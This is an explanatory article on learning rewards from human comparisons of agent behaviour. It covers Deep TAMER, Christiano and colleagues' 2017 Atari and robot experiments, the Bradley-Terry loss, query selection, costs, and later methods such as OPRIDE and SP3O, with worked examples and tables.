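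Bowling suits this method unusually well because the player makes only a few decisions per ball, the result is visible within seconds, and one ball hardly affects the next. In a game where a good move brings a benefit after several minutes, the trainer would have to recognise it before seeing the result. Warnell and colleagues tested no other game, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) tested both approaches in the three-dimensional game Minecraft. It introduced Deep COACH, which also learns from raw pixels, and compared it with Deep TAMER and the original COACH.

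Deep TAMER's trainer still had to watch the agent all the time. The comparison method, which Christiano and colleagues published in the same year, uses a deep reward model that lets the agent practise without anyone watching. Warnell and colleagues object that this took about 10 million steps in a simulator, while their Deep TAMER agents needed a few thousand steps and an ordinary laptop. Deep TAMER therefore looks better suited to robots that have no simulator, and the comparison method to games that can run unattended.

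### Preference-based policy learning

Before either of these, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had combined comparisons with a learned score, a method they called preference-based policy learning. In their 2011 version, a robot demonstrates a policy, and a person ranks it against earlier ones. The program learns a score that agrees with the rankings and searches for a policy with a high score, which the robot demonstrates next. This is close to The Approximate User, except that the person judges behaviour instead of drawings.

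Each ranking constrains the score. If a program describes a run by a list of features φ and scores it as *w* · φ (each feature times its weight, added up), then preferring run A to run B means

*w* · (φ<sub>A</sub> − φ<sub>B</sub>) > 0

With two features, if the person prefers A = (3, 1) to B = (1, 2), then 2*w*<sub>1</sub> > *w*<sub>2</sub>. This rules out every pair of weights in which the second is at least twice the first. A few more answers can narrow the possibilities considerably if there are few weights and the program chooses its questions well. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues had the program choose which policy to demonstrate based on how useful the person's answer was likely to be. A couple of dozen rankings were then enough for Mountain Car and for a simulated cancer treatment.

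Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) showed the judge pairs of short stretches of behaviour instead of whole runs. They assumed that the judge had a target policy in mind and preferred whichever stretch was closer to it. Their program kept a probability for each possible target and updated it after every answer. The answers came from a simulated judge built on the same assumption, so the experiments could not show how well the method would work with real people.

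Christiano and colleagues explain why this work was confined to small problems. Akrour's tasks had at most four degrees of freedom or a small number of discrete states, and both groups relied on hand-designed features. A few dozen rankings can determine a handful of weights, but they contain only a few dozen bits of information, far too little to train a network that takes the pixels of an Atari screen as input. People also compared whole runs, so they could not say which part of a run had made them prefer it.

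## How did Atari agents learn from comparisons of short clips?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used thousands of comparisons of short clips instead of a few dozen rankings of whole runs, as Akrour had. A person needed only three to five seconds for each comparison.

### Three processes at once

The system runs three processes at the same time. In one, the agent plays the game and learns from the reward model's rewards. In another, the program cuts pairs of clips from the agent's play and sends them to a person to compare. In the third, the program retrains the reward model on the person's answers.

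Suppose the goal in Enduro is to overtake other cars. At first the agent steers at random, and the judge prefers clips in which its car gets closer to the one in front. The reward model learns to give more reward when the gap is small, so the agent learns to close gaps. Some of the next clips then show the car overtaking, so the judge can now prefer overtaking to following.

The agent needs a learning algorithm that can cope with a reward model that keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly. For Atari they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), and for simulated robots they used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how much the policy can change in one update.

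The first 500 Atari comparisons come from clips of an untrained agent. The program trains the reward model on these before the agent starts learning, so that the agent does not pick up bad habits by chasing meaningless rewards. After *T* steps of training, the program asks questions at a rate roughly proportional to

5,000,000 / (*T* + 5,000,000)

The rate of new comparisons halves by 5 million steps and falls to a tenth by 45 million. Early answers give the agent a good start, and later ones correct the reward model in situations the agent has only just reached. The program trains the Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new answers carry enough weight. When the researchers collected every comparison at the beginning instead of throughout training, some agents learned strange behaviour, such as endless rallies in Pong.

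An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, which at 15 steps per second is about 926 hours of play. Each clip was 25 steps long, or 1.7 seconds. With 5,500 comparisons of two clips each, the judges saw at most 275,000 steps. That is about five hours of play, or 0.55% of the total.

### From comparisons to rewards

The reward model gives a number for every step, but the judge only says which of two clips is better. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues add up the model's rewards over each clip and turn the totals into a prediction of the judge's answer. If the totals are *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted probability that the judge prefers clip A is

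*P* = e<sup>*R*<sub>A</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*R*<sub>A</sub></sup> + e<sup>*R*<sub>B</sub></sup>)

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to derive scores from paired comparisons. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts how often one will beat the other. A difference of 1 in total reward between two clips corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

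If the totals are 2 and 1, then *P* = e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the judge prefers A. Training then reduces the cross-entropy loss, which measures how poorly the predictions fit the answers. For one comparison, it is

*L* = −[μ<sub>A</sub> ln *P* + μ<sub>B</sub> ln(1 − *P*)]

where μ<sub>A</sub> is 1 and μ<sub>B</sub> is 0 if the judge chose A, and the other way round if the judge chose B. For a tie, both are 0.5. The program discards pairs that the judge could not compare. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if the judge chooses A and 1.31 if the judge chooses B.

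When the judge chooses clip A, training raises the predicted rewards for the steps in A and lowers those for the steps in B. If the difference between the clips' total rewards grows from 1 to 2, the predicted probability that the judge prefers A rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. One answer isn't enough to tell which of A's 25 steps impressed the judge. But over thousands of answers, screens that show an overtake appear more often in the preferred clips, so their rewards rise more than those of other screens.

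When the two totals are far apart, the formula treats the answer as almost certain, but a person can press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) use the same adjustment in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* and write it as 0.9*P* + 0.05.

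| Totals for A and B | Judge's choice | Predicted chance of that choice | Loss | Chance after the 10% allowance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | A | 73% | 0.31 | 71% | 0.35 |
| 2 and 1 | B | 27% | 1.31 | 29% | 1.23 |
| 10 and 0 | B | 0.005% | 10.0 | 5% | 3.0 |

The last row shows why the allowance matters. Without it, one mistaken answer to an easy question would add as much to the loss as 32 correct predictions like the one in the first row, and training might distort the reward model to fit that mistake. A judge who answers at random 10% of the time is wrong 5% of the time, since half the random answers are right by luck. Ibarz and colleagues measured error rates of 5% to 10% in their experiments with human judges, so the assumed 5% was reasonable, though at the low end of that range.

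Adding 5 to the reward for every step would not change any prediction, because both clips' totals would rise equally. The program therefore rescales the reward model's output to an average of zero and a fixed spread before using it to train the agent. This is easy to get wrong. In the 2018 blog post *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, a programmer who rebuilt the system describes spending a couple of months on failed training runs while the reward model's predictions looked fine. The programmer eventually traced the failures to errors in normalising the rewards and the pixel data.

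The Bradley-Terry formula is still the usual way to learn a reward from comparisons. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to clips where judges also record why they chose as they did. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives the same formula for training language models, with two replies to a prompt instead of two clips. It notes that the formula can represent only transitive preferences, a limit the formula shares with The Approximate User.

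### Which clips should the judge see?

Most pairs of clips would add little to the reward model's training, because it can already predict which clip a person would prefer. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of three reward models. Each model learns from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. The agent's reward is the average of the three models' rescaled outputs.

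The ensemble also helps to choose which pairs of clips the judge compares. The program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, has each model predict the judge's answer, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions differ most. Suppose the three models put the chance of A winning at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and all put it at 0.5 for another. The average is 0.5 both times, but the program chooses the first pair because the judge's answer will show that at least one model is wrong, whereas the second pair may just be two equally good clips.

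Choosing the pairs that the ensemble of models disagreed about most did not work very well. Christiano and colleagues compared this method with picking pairs at random and found that on some tasks the agent did worse with it. They call their measure of uncertainty a crude approximation, and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer was likely to improve the agent. Ibarz and colleagues found the ensemble's choices no better than random ones and dropped the ensemble, which had also slowed down training. One possible explanation is that the models disagree most about strange clips, so the judge spends time on situations that hardly matter.

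### Keeping the goal out of the game

Atari games show the score on the screen, so a reward model could learn to rely on it alone. The researchers covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games. They also hid the count of remaining enemies in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

The way games end can also give an agent information about the task that did not come from human preferences. If an untrained reward model gives a small positive reward at every step, an agent earns more by staying alive longer, so it could learn to avoid dying even before anyone has compared any clips. To prevent this, the researchers did not tell the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended, so play appeared to continue without interruption. On the robot tasks, where an attempt normally ends when the robot falls over, they replaced the ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn from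 comparisons.

Hiding the endings caused a problem in Seaquest, where a submarine has to shoot enemies, rescue divers and surface before its air runs out. Ibarz and colleagues, who used the same arrangement in 2018, found that their agents never learned to surface. The synthetic judge, a program that based its answers on the game's score, slightly penalised the end of a game, but the agent could more than make up for the penalty by using the extra time to shoot.

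### What were the judges told?

Most of the human judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes, because a two-second clip of an unfamiliar game is hard to understand. They were told to "select the one in which better things happen" and given a line or two on what counted as good in each game. In Breakout, for instance, they were to reward hitting the ball and breaking blocks, and to penalise letting the ball fall.

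The contractors were also told to judge only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there. An agent with three lives left was to count as no better than one with a single life. If a clip began after the agent had been killed, they were to treat it as average play. These rules fit the formula, which adds up only what happens inside each clip.

People may not naturally judge clips this way. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) gives the example of two clips in which a robot is equally far from its goal on average, but is approaching it in one and moving away in the other. Totals based on distance alone would be equal, but most people would prefer the first clip because they can see where the robot is heading.

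Some of the instructions for the robot tasks nearly spelled out the reward function. For a robot arm that had to reach a dot, contractors were told that staying at a middling distance was better than being close for part of the clip and far away for the rest. These experiments therefore tested whether comparisons could convey a goal that the researchers already knew how to describe. The researchers chose known goals deliberately so that they could score the results.

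### How well did the agents play?

The researchers trained an agent on each of seven Atari games with 5,500 human comparisons. They also trained agents with a synthetic judge and, as a baseline, agents that learned directly from the game's score.

Results with the synthetic judge show how well the method works when every answer matches the score. The table combines the 2017 results with scores that Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018. Their agents learned with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and trains repeatedly on stored experience.

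| Game | Synthetic judge compared with the baseline, 2017 | Score with A2C and 5,500 comparisons, 2017 | Score with DQN and 6,800 comparisons, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Equal or close | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Pong | Equal or close | 20 | 19 |
| Seaquest | Close in the end, but slower | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Qbert | Close in the end, but slower | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Space Invaders | Worse, but often passed the first level | – | – |
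| Breakout | Worse | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | Both found it hard to learn | 0 | 1,600 |

In BeamRider and Pong, the agents needed only 3,300 synthetic comparisons to match or approach the baseline. A Pong score is the winning margin in a game to 21 points, so 20 is nearly perfect. In Breakout, Christiano and colleagues mention a score of 50 with enough comparisons, which is still below the baseline.

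In most games, agents trained on human comparisons did about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic comparisons, or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human answers produced about the same performance as roughly 3,300 error-free synthetic ones, or 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to individual mistakes, differences between contractors who judged the same run, and uneven working hours. If a contractor answers hundreds of questions in one sitting and then none for hours, the answers all concern the agent's behaviour at one stage of training.

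In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour. The agent trained by people never got past the first level, but the one trained by the synthetic judge eventually came close to the baseline. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game are confusing. Ibarz and colleagues later found that their human-trained reward model missed small differences, such as whether the agent had changed one cube or two, while the synthetic judge's model captured them.

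In Enduro, by contrast, people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, so the agent received useful reward before it had passed a single car. It clearly beat the baseline, and *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes the result as superhuman. The synthetic judge gave no credit for nearly overtaking, and the agent trained on its comparisons scored 0.

DQN also solved the problem without human judgement, reaching about 1,600 in Enduro with a synthetic judge. Christiano and colleagues say that their human-trained agent did about as well as DQN trained on the real score. Human feedback therefore seems to have made up for a weakness in A2C, which rarely overtook another car by chance. The algorithm mattered in other games too. DQN did five times as well as A2C in Breakout but less than a third as well in BeamRider.

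Comparisons between human and synthetic judges need some caution because each human result comes from a single run, while the others average three. Reinforcement learning results vary a great deal from run to run. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes three reruns of a set-up that had already worked on a very simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, and only one succeeded. A small difference in one game could easily be luck. The failure in Qbert and the success in Enduro are more convincing because the gaps are large and have plausible explanations.

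The published accounts also differ in tone. Leike and colleagues, who all worked on the project, wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in games such as Qbert and Breakout, but the paper reports substantial improvement in Breakout, at least with a synthetic judge. Both descriptions may be fair, since a score of 20 in Breakout is far better than random play but still poor. An expert game tester whose play Ibarz and colleagues used averaged 38.

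Researchers still use Atari games for this kind of test. *OPRIDE* (2026), for example, trained agents on five of them using 50 comparisons per game from each of 15 people.

### Did robots learn more easily?

Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. These included balancing a pendulum, reaching for a dot and making simulated bodies run. The robot agents received numbers such as positions and speeds instead of screen images, so the reward model could be much smaller, with two layers of 64 nodes. The judges still watched video clips, each 1.5 seconds long.

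With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched the baseline on all eight tasks, though their progress was less steady. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful. The results were better than in Atari and took about an eighth as many comparisons, but the goals were also simpler. Most of the true reward functions were fixed formulas involving distance, position and speed.

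With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better on average than agents trained on the true reward, even though the synthetic judge's answers came from that same reward. The reward model may have learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to something good, so the agent got credit earlier. Christiano and colleagues also mention more ordinary explanations in the conference version, such as differences in the scale of the rewards and in a setting that encouraged the agent to explore.

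Human feedback had its clearest success with Ant, a four-legged robot. The contractors were first told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and the resulting agent did much better than the one trained by the synthetic judge. The true reward function also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. As in Enduro, human feedback worked better than the reward function because people rewarded behaviour that helped the agent learn, rather than only the final result.

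The standard reward functions penalise robots for using a lot of force at their joints. Human judges can't see this force in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty when they switched to human feedback.

### Can people teach a goal that has no score?

To show what the method was for, the researchers taught three behaviours that the games and simulators did not reward. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat the flip. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. In Enduro, an agent learned to stay level with other cars after about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play.

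OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares the backflip with one produced by a hand-written reward function. The formula took two hours to write:

reward = *b* × (1 + 0.3*h* + 0.1*v* + 0.05*s*)

Here *b* measures backward rotation, *h* the robot's height, *v* how hard its joints are working in the direction they are already moving, and *s* its backward movement. Since *b* multiplies everything else, the robot gets no reward unless it rotates backward. The formula produced a backflip, but OpenAI describes it as much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

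In this case, judging took less time than programming and produced a flip the researchers preferred. But they also chose the task, wrote the formula and decided which flip was more elegant. A fairer test would have several people write formulas, several others make comparisons, and a third group rate the flips without knowing how the robots had learned them.

The Enduro agent stayed almost exactly level with moving cars for a substantial part of the game, but it had trouble when the scenery changed as the game went on. The reward model may have had too few comparisons to learn that the colour of the landscape did not matter. The contractors' guide also covers this task. Under the guide, having no other cars around was acceptable, which resolves one of the questions that make the goal awkward to program.

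The researchers judged all three new behaviours. Leike and colleagues list the backflip among the behaviours the system could learn from a non-expert, but the paper gives no example of a non-expert teaching a new behaviour. A non-expert likely could, since the contractors taught the standard tasks successfully after reading a few lines of instructions. It is less clear how well a non-expert would do without a researcher to turn a vague goal into rules for deciding between similar clips.

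The new behaviours have no true score, so the paper assesses them only through descriptions and videos. Anyone can see that Hopper is doing backflips, which is good evidence that the method can teach such a goal. The descriptions and videos do not show how reliably the method does this, or how many comparisons a second attempt would take.

### Which parts of the method mattered?

A reviewer for NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the work, noted that it contained little theory and no guarantees. The evidence for each part of the method comes from ablations, experiments in which the researchers removed or replaced one part and retrained the agents. These experiments used synthetic judges, with 700 comparisons on the robot tasks and usually 5,500 in Atari.

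In one ablation, the synthetic judge gave the exact total reward for each clip instead of comparing clips, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. Rewards there vary greatly in size, and a few very large values may dominate training when the model has to predict exact totals. Comparisons only require the model to rank the clips correctly.

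In Atari, comparisons and scores often gave very different results, but neither was consistently better. The researchers had reduced each Atari reward to little more than its sign, so a large bonus counted no more than a single point and scale was no longer a problem. The scores in both settings were perfectly accurate. People's scores are less consistent than their comparisons, so comparisons would probably have a larger advantage with real judges.

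On the robot tasks, agents did much worse when people compared single moments instead of the same number of clips. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. Suppose a judge needs three seconds to understand any clip. Cutting the clips from 1.5 seconds to half a second would then save almost no time and lose two thirds of the footage. But once clips are long enough to understand easily, judging time grows in proportion to their length, so two short clips provide more information than one clip twice as long. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in this way.

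Assmus and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 2026 for a method that trains the policy directly from comparisons, without a reward model. They assume that a judge values both what happens in a clip and what is likely to follow, and that the judge's guess about what follows can be wrong by up to ν. They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the error in estimating how good a policy is will be at most

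(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(*L* ln(2/δ) / *N*) + γ<sup>*L*−1</sup>ν

where *L* is the length of a clip in steps, *N* is the number of steps the judge watches in total, and γ is the discount factor. Longer clips increase the first term, because the judge sees fewer of them in the same time. They reduce the second, because less depends on the judge's guess. With γ = 0.99, going from 1 step to 25 multiplies the first term by five and reduces the second by about a fifth. Longer clips are therefore worthwhile only if the judge watches enough footage to keep the first term small.

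When Assmus and colleagues tested this on Half-Cheetah with simulated judges, the best clip length did increase with the amount of footage. The practical limit also depends on the task. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated Hopper clips of up to 200 steps, because 50 were too few to judge its behaviour properly. The robot clips in 2017 were only 15 to 60 steps long, but those judges had the easier job of comparing two clips instead of rating one.

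### How much did it cost?

Christiano and colleagues estimate that training one Atari agent costs about $25 for computing and $36 for labour. The computing figure covers one day on a machine with 16 processors and a graphics card, rented at about $700 a month. For labour, they assume that 5,000 comparisons take five hours at the US minimum wage, then $7.25 an hour.

A rate of 1,000 comparisons an hour would mean one answer every 3.6 seconds without a break. Ibarz and colleagues assume a slower rate of 750 an hour, at which all 5,500 comparisons would take more than seven hours and cost about $53. At either rate, the human judgements cost about as much as the computing. Christiano and colleagues took this as a sign that reducing the number of comparisons further would soon stop saving much money.

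The estimate covers one successful run but not the work leading up to it. The programmer who rebuilt the system in 2018 spent about $850 on computing over eight months of spare-time work, and most of the working hours went on finding errors. A test on Pong cost about $15 because a result meant little until three separate runs had produced it.

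## How many human judgements does an agent need?

The Atari agents of 2017 learned from 5,500 human comparisons each, but several methods from 2026 train simulated robots with only ten. Some of this reduction comes from making better use of each comparison. However, many of the newer agents also start with recordings of earlier play, and in most experiments a program makes the comparisons instead of a person.

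### Exploring before asking

A judge's first answers are of little use if the agent can hardly move. Two clips of a robot twitching on the floor look much the same, so comparing them teaches the reward model almost nothing about walking. *PEBBLE* (2021) introduced a method in which the agent tries to reach many different situations before anyone gives feedback, so the first clips the judge sees already differ in useful ways.

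PEBBLE also reuses old experience. The rewards stored with earlier play become outdated whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates them all after every update. Suppose a robot briefly stood on one leg early in training and the reward model scored this 0.1. If the judge later favours this behaviour, the updated model might score it 0.9, and the agent can learn from the early attempt using the new score. An agent trained only on recent play, as with the A2C algorithm used in 2017, would have to discover the behaviour again.

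In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the program does even more of its learning before it receives any feedback. From recordings without rewards, it learns which situations tend to follow from which actions. It also learns a family of policies, each identified by a list of 50 or 100 numbers that represents a goal. The comparisons are then needed mainly to find the right list, a much smaller job than training a reward model from scratch. On a simulated four-legged robot, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%.

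Agents did best when the program adjusted the networks as well as searching for the list. On four tasks with a two-legged walker, they averaged 763 with both steps and 533 with the search alone.

### Choosing which recordings to compare

Yang and colleagues' method uses offline preference learning, in which the agent does not play during training. In the usual version, a judge compares clips from a fixed set of recordings, a reward model learns from the judge's answers and assigns a reward to every recorded step, and a learning algorithm then works out a policy from the recordings and their rewards.

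*OPRIDE* (2026) describes a way to train an agent with very few questions. It argues that asking about the clips with the most uncertain rewards is inefficient. Suppose two actions end the game, with rewards that could be anywhere between −1 and 1, while two others lead to a good position and have a known reward of 0. The first two actions have the most uncertain rewards, but a good agent would take neither, so it does not matter which is worse.

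OPRIDE therefore looks for disagreement about value, the total reward that is likely to follow. It trains two reward models and a value function for each, *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub>. It then chooses the clips A and B that maximise

| [*V*<sub>1</sub>(A) − *V*<sub>2</sub>(A)] − [*V*<sub>1</sub>(B) − *V*<sub>2</sub>(B)] |

Suppose *V*<sub>1</sub> scores A at 9 and B at 3, while *V*<sub>2</sub> scores A at 4 and B at 8. The result is |6 − (−4)| = 10, and the judge's answer will contradict one of the two. If *V*<sub>1</sub> instead scores A at 9 and B at 8, and *V*<sub>2</sub> scores A at 4 and B at 3, the result is 0. The two functions still score each clip differently, but both put A ahead by 1, so there is little reason to ask the judge.

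A reward model trained on ten answers will still be wrong in places, and an agent that plans far ahead may pursue rewards that the model overestimates. OPRIDE reduces this risk by lowering the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of steps on which the value estimates vary most. Reward that comes after five such steps in a row counts for only 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%, of its full value.

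The researchers tested each part on Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm, with synthetic judges. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, agents with the lower discount factor averaged 58 over seven tasks when the program picked pairs at random, 57 when it picked those with the greatest disagreement about reward, and 83 with OPRIDE's rule. Ibarz and colleagues also found little or no benefit from choosing by disagreement in Atari games. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), one method did far worse on two of 12 tasks with pairs chosen by disagreement than with random ones.

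With ten comparisons per task, OPRIDE had the best average score on 18 of 24 Meta-World tasks and tied for the best on one. It was not always ahead, and on a basketball task it scored 61 while an older method scored 83. The researchers also varied the number of comparisons on four tasks:

| Task | Copying the recordings | 10 comparisons | 20 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 13.2 | 50.3 | 75.9 | 79.1 | 79.9 |
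| Push coffee cup | 2.5 | 56.7 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 59.5 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 26.6 | 30.6 | 35.7 | 38.3 |
| Push | 1.2 | 50.9 | 76.8 | 82.7 | 84.0 |

Going from 30 comparisons to 100 added less than three points on every task. The disassembly agent levelled off at a low score, so something other than the number of comparisons probably limited its performance, such as the quality of the recordings.

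In the Atari test, fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game, on pairs that OPRIDE had selected. The table compares the results with those of Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), a 2021 method that came second in all five games.

| Game | OPRIDE | IDRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| Breakout | 257 | 154 |
| Qbert | 13,535 | 8,294 |
| Seaquest | 3,478 | 2,941 |
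| Asterix | 427 | 357 |

The Breakout score is far above the 20 and 100 that agents reached in 2017 and 2018 with thousands of comparisons. But those agents learned the game from scratch, while OPRIDE's learned from recordings. The researchers describe how they made the recordings for the robot arm but not for Atari, so readers can't tell how much of the skill was already in the recordings. They also don't say whether each agent learned from all 750 answers or from one person's 50.

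### Letting ten answers label thousands of clips

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's answers to label other pairs automatically. A network already trained on videos of everyday human activities turns each clip into a list of numbers, so that similar clips get similar lists. If the judge preferred clip A to clip B, and new clips C and D resemble A and B respectively, the program labels C as preferred to D.

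It measures the resemblance with optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections at the lowest total cost. Suppose the matching gives A–C and B–D a weight of 0.4 each, and A–D and B–C a weight of 0.1 each. The evidence that C is better is

0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15

The largest possible value here is 0.25, so the score is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. The program keeps a label only if its score passes a threshold, which Luu and colleagues set between 0.15 and 0.45 in their simulations.

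The program used ten labelled pairs to label up to 50,000 more. On four walking and hopping datasets, agents trained with the added labels scored an average of 92.8, compared with 65.3 when the reward model learned from the ten pairs alone and 93.6 when the agents had the true reward. On four Meta-World tasks, the average success rate was 67.6% with the added labels, 31.0% with the ten pairs alone and 71.0% with the true reward. The automatic labels agreed with the true reward more than 90% of the time on most tasks, but only 67% of the time on one that involved sweeping a puck into a hole.

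### Learning without a reward model

A reward model takes extra computation and can be wrong, so some researchers train the policy directly on the comparisons. SP3O, the method that Assmus and colleagues introduced in 2026, has the current policy play ten runs, cuts them into clips and pairs the clips at random. Several judges compare each pair, and the program uses the Bradley-Terry formula in reverse to estimate how much better one clip is. If 35 of 50 answers favour A, the estimated difference is

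*D* = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The program then makes the actions in A more probable and those in B less probable, in proportion to *D*. It limits how much the policy can change before new clips replace the old ones. Unlike earlier methods of this kind, SP3O does not need both clips to start from the same situation.

Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on three simulated bodies, Ant, Half-Cheetah and Swimmer, against three methods that compare whole runs. As the runs got longer, SP3O's reward per step rose for Ant and Swimmer and stayed level for Half-Cheetah. The other methods all got worse on Swimmer and had mixed results on Ant and Half-Cheetah. On the longest runs, SP3O did best for each body with at least one of the three clip lengths the researchers tried, but a user would not know in advance which one to choose.

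SP3O also made a language model's replies less toxic by comparing sentences instead of whole replies. It did better than Online DPO and about as well as P3O. When the replies were longer, it reduced toxicity sooner than either of those methods.

With runs of 1,000 steps and clips of 50, SP3O's set-up implies 900 pairs per update, 50 answers per pair and 100 updates, or 4.5 million answers. At 1,000 answers an hour, that would take 4,500 hours. A reward model trained on old answers can score new play, but SP3O needs new answers for each version of the policy. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only settings where feedback is easy to get. All their judges were programs, and in the robot tests the programs also took into account the reward that the agent earned after the clip ended, which a human viewer could not know.

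Other methods without a reward model learn from recordings and need far fewer answers. In the OPRIDE experiments, Inverse Preference Learning and Contrastive Preference Learning averaged 56 and 57 on ten Meta-World tasks, compared with 31 for a standard reward model and 67 for OPRIDE. (OPRIDE's reported average is 65.3, but its ten listed scores average 67.3.) Luu and colleagues conclude that reward models outperform methods without one when labels are scarce. Their walking and hopping results support this, but on Meta-World their simplest reward model did worse than all three methods without a reward model.

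### How far do synthetic judges mislead?

Researchers use synthetic judges because people are too slow for repeated tests of many algorithms. But a judge that never makes a mistake could favour methods that would fail with real people. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced a benchmark whose judges are irrational in various ways.

*RIME* (2024) gives exact rules for three of these judges. The "oracle" always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. The "mistake" judge gives the opposite answer with a fixed probability. The "equal" judge declares a tie if the totals differ by less than

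δ = (*H* / *T*) × *R*<sub>avg</sub> × 0.1

where *H* is the length of the clip, *T* is the length of a full run, and *R*<sub>avg</sub> is the current policy's average total reward. For clips of 50 steps from runs of 1,000, and a policy that earns 400, δ is 2. If the policy improves to 800, δ rises to 4, so the judge becomes less sensitive to small differences as the agent gets better.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adds differences in taste between its synthetic users, who score each clip on the same three measures but weight them differently. Random errors change 16% or 28% of their answers.

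These judges all start from a formula and then depart from it, but a person may be judging something the formula does not measure. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), a person compared 1,000 pairs of clips of a drone learning to fly a loop. Leaving out ties, the person agreed with a hand-written reward function only 60.7% of the time, not much more often than a coin toss would. Yet the agent trained on the person's answers flew the loop in simulation and on a real drone, which suggests that many of the disagreements were about what makes a good loop rather than random mistakes.

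Yang and colleagues found even less agreement in two sets of human judgements about a robot hand manipulating a pen. The judgements contradicted the true reward 60% and 55% of the time, but the agents trained on them still scored 70 and 89. Yang and colleagues treat the contradictions as noise, but when they added random errors at a similar rate to the judgements for the four-legged robot, every method they tested did much worse. So in the pen tasks, either people were judging something the score leaves out, or the agents learned most of their skill from the recordings.

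Luu and colleagues compared synthetic and human judges, using ten comparisons per dataset. For the robot arm, the human judges were four people with no background in robotics. For the other tasks, the human judgements came from an earlier study. The table also shows the results of copying the recordings and of learning from the true reward.

| Task and recordings | Copying | Synthetic judge | Human judges | True reward |
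|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half expert play | 55.1 | 105.7 | 109.3 | 104.5 |
| Walker, from a half-trained agent | 19.2 | 66.3 | 59.4 | 72.6 |
| Walker, half expert play | 100.4 | 108.1 | 90.8 | 109.9 |
| Open door | 57.5 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 79.2 |
| Open drawer | 61.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 83.2 |
| Slide plate | 39.1 | 57.6 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Sweep into hole | 49.3 | 57.6 | 56.8 | 65.6 |
| Average | 54.6 | 78.6 | 75.5 | 81.6 |

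Most of the gap between the two averages comes from one Walker dataset, where the agent scored 17 points lower with human judgements. On the other six datasets, the average difference was less than one point. The robot-arm results were especially close, perhaps because it is easier to see whether a door has opened than to tell which of two walks is better.

Synthetic judges can also make a method look worse than it is. On another Hopper dataset, synthetic labels were ineffective even in large numbers, so Luu and colleagues used human labels in their main results.

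### What label counts leave out

The work involved in ten comparisons depends partly on the length of the clips. These were 25 steps long in the 2017 Atari experiments, 50 in OPRIDE's and 100 in Luu and colleagues' walking tasks. Yang and colleagues normally used 200 steps, but when they cut this to 25 on the walker, the average score was slightly higher (776 instead of 763). A judge would then have to watch only an eighth as much footage, although the score for ordinary walking fell from 962 to 874. OPRIDE also retrains its models after every answer, so a judge has to wait between questions.

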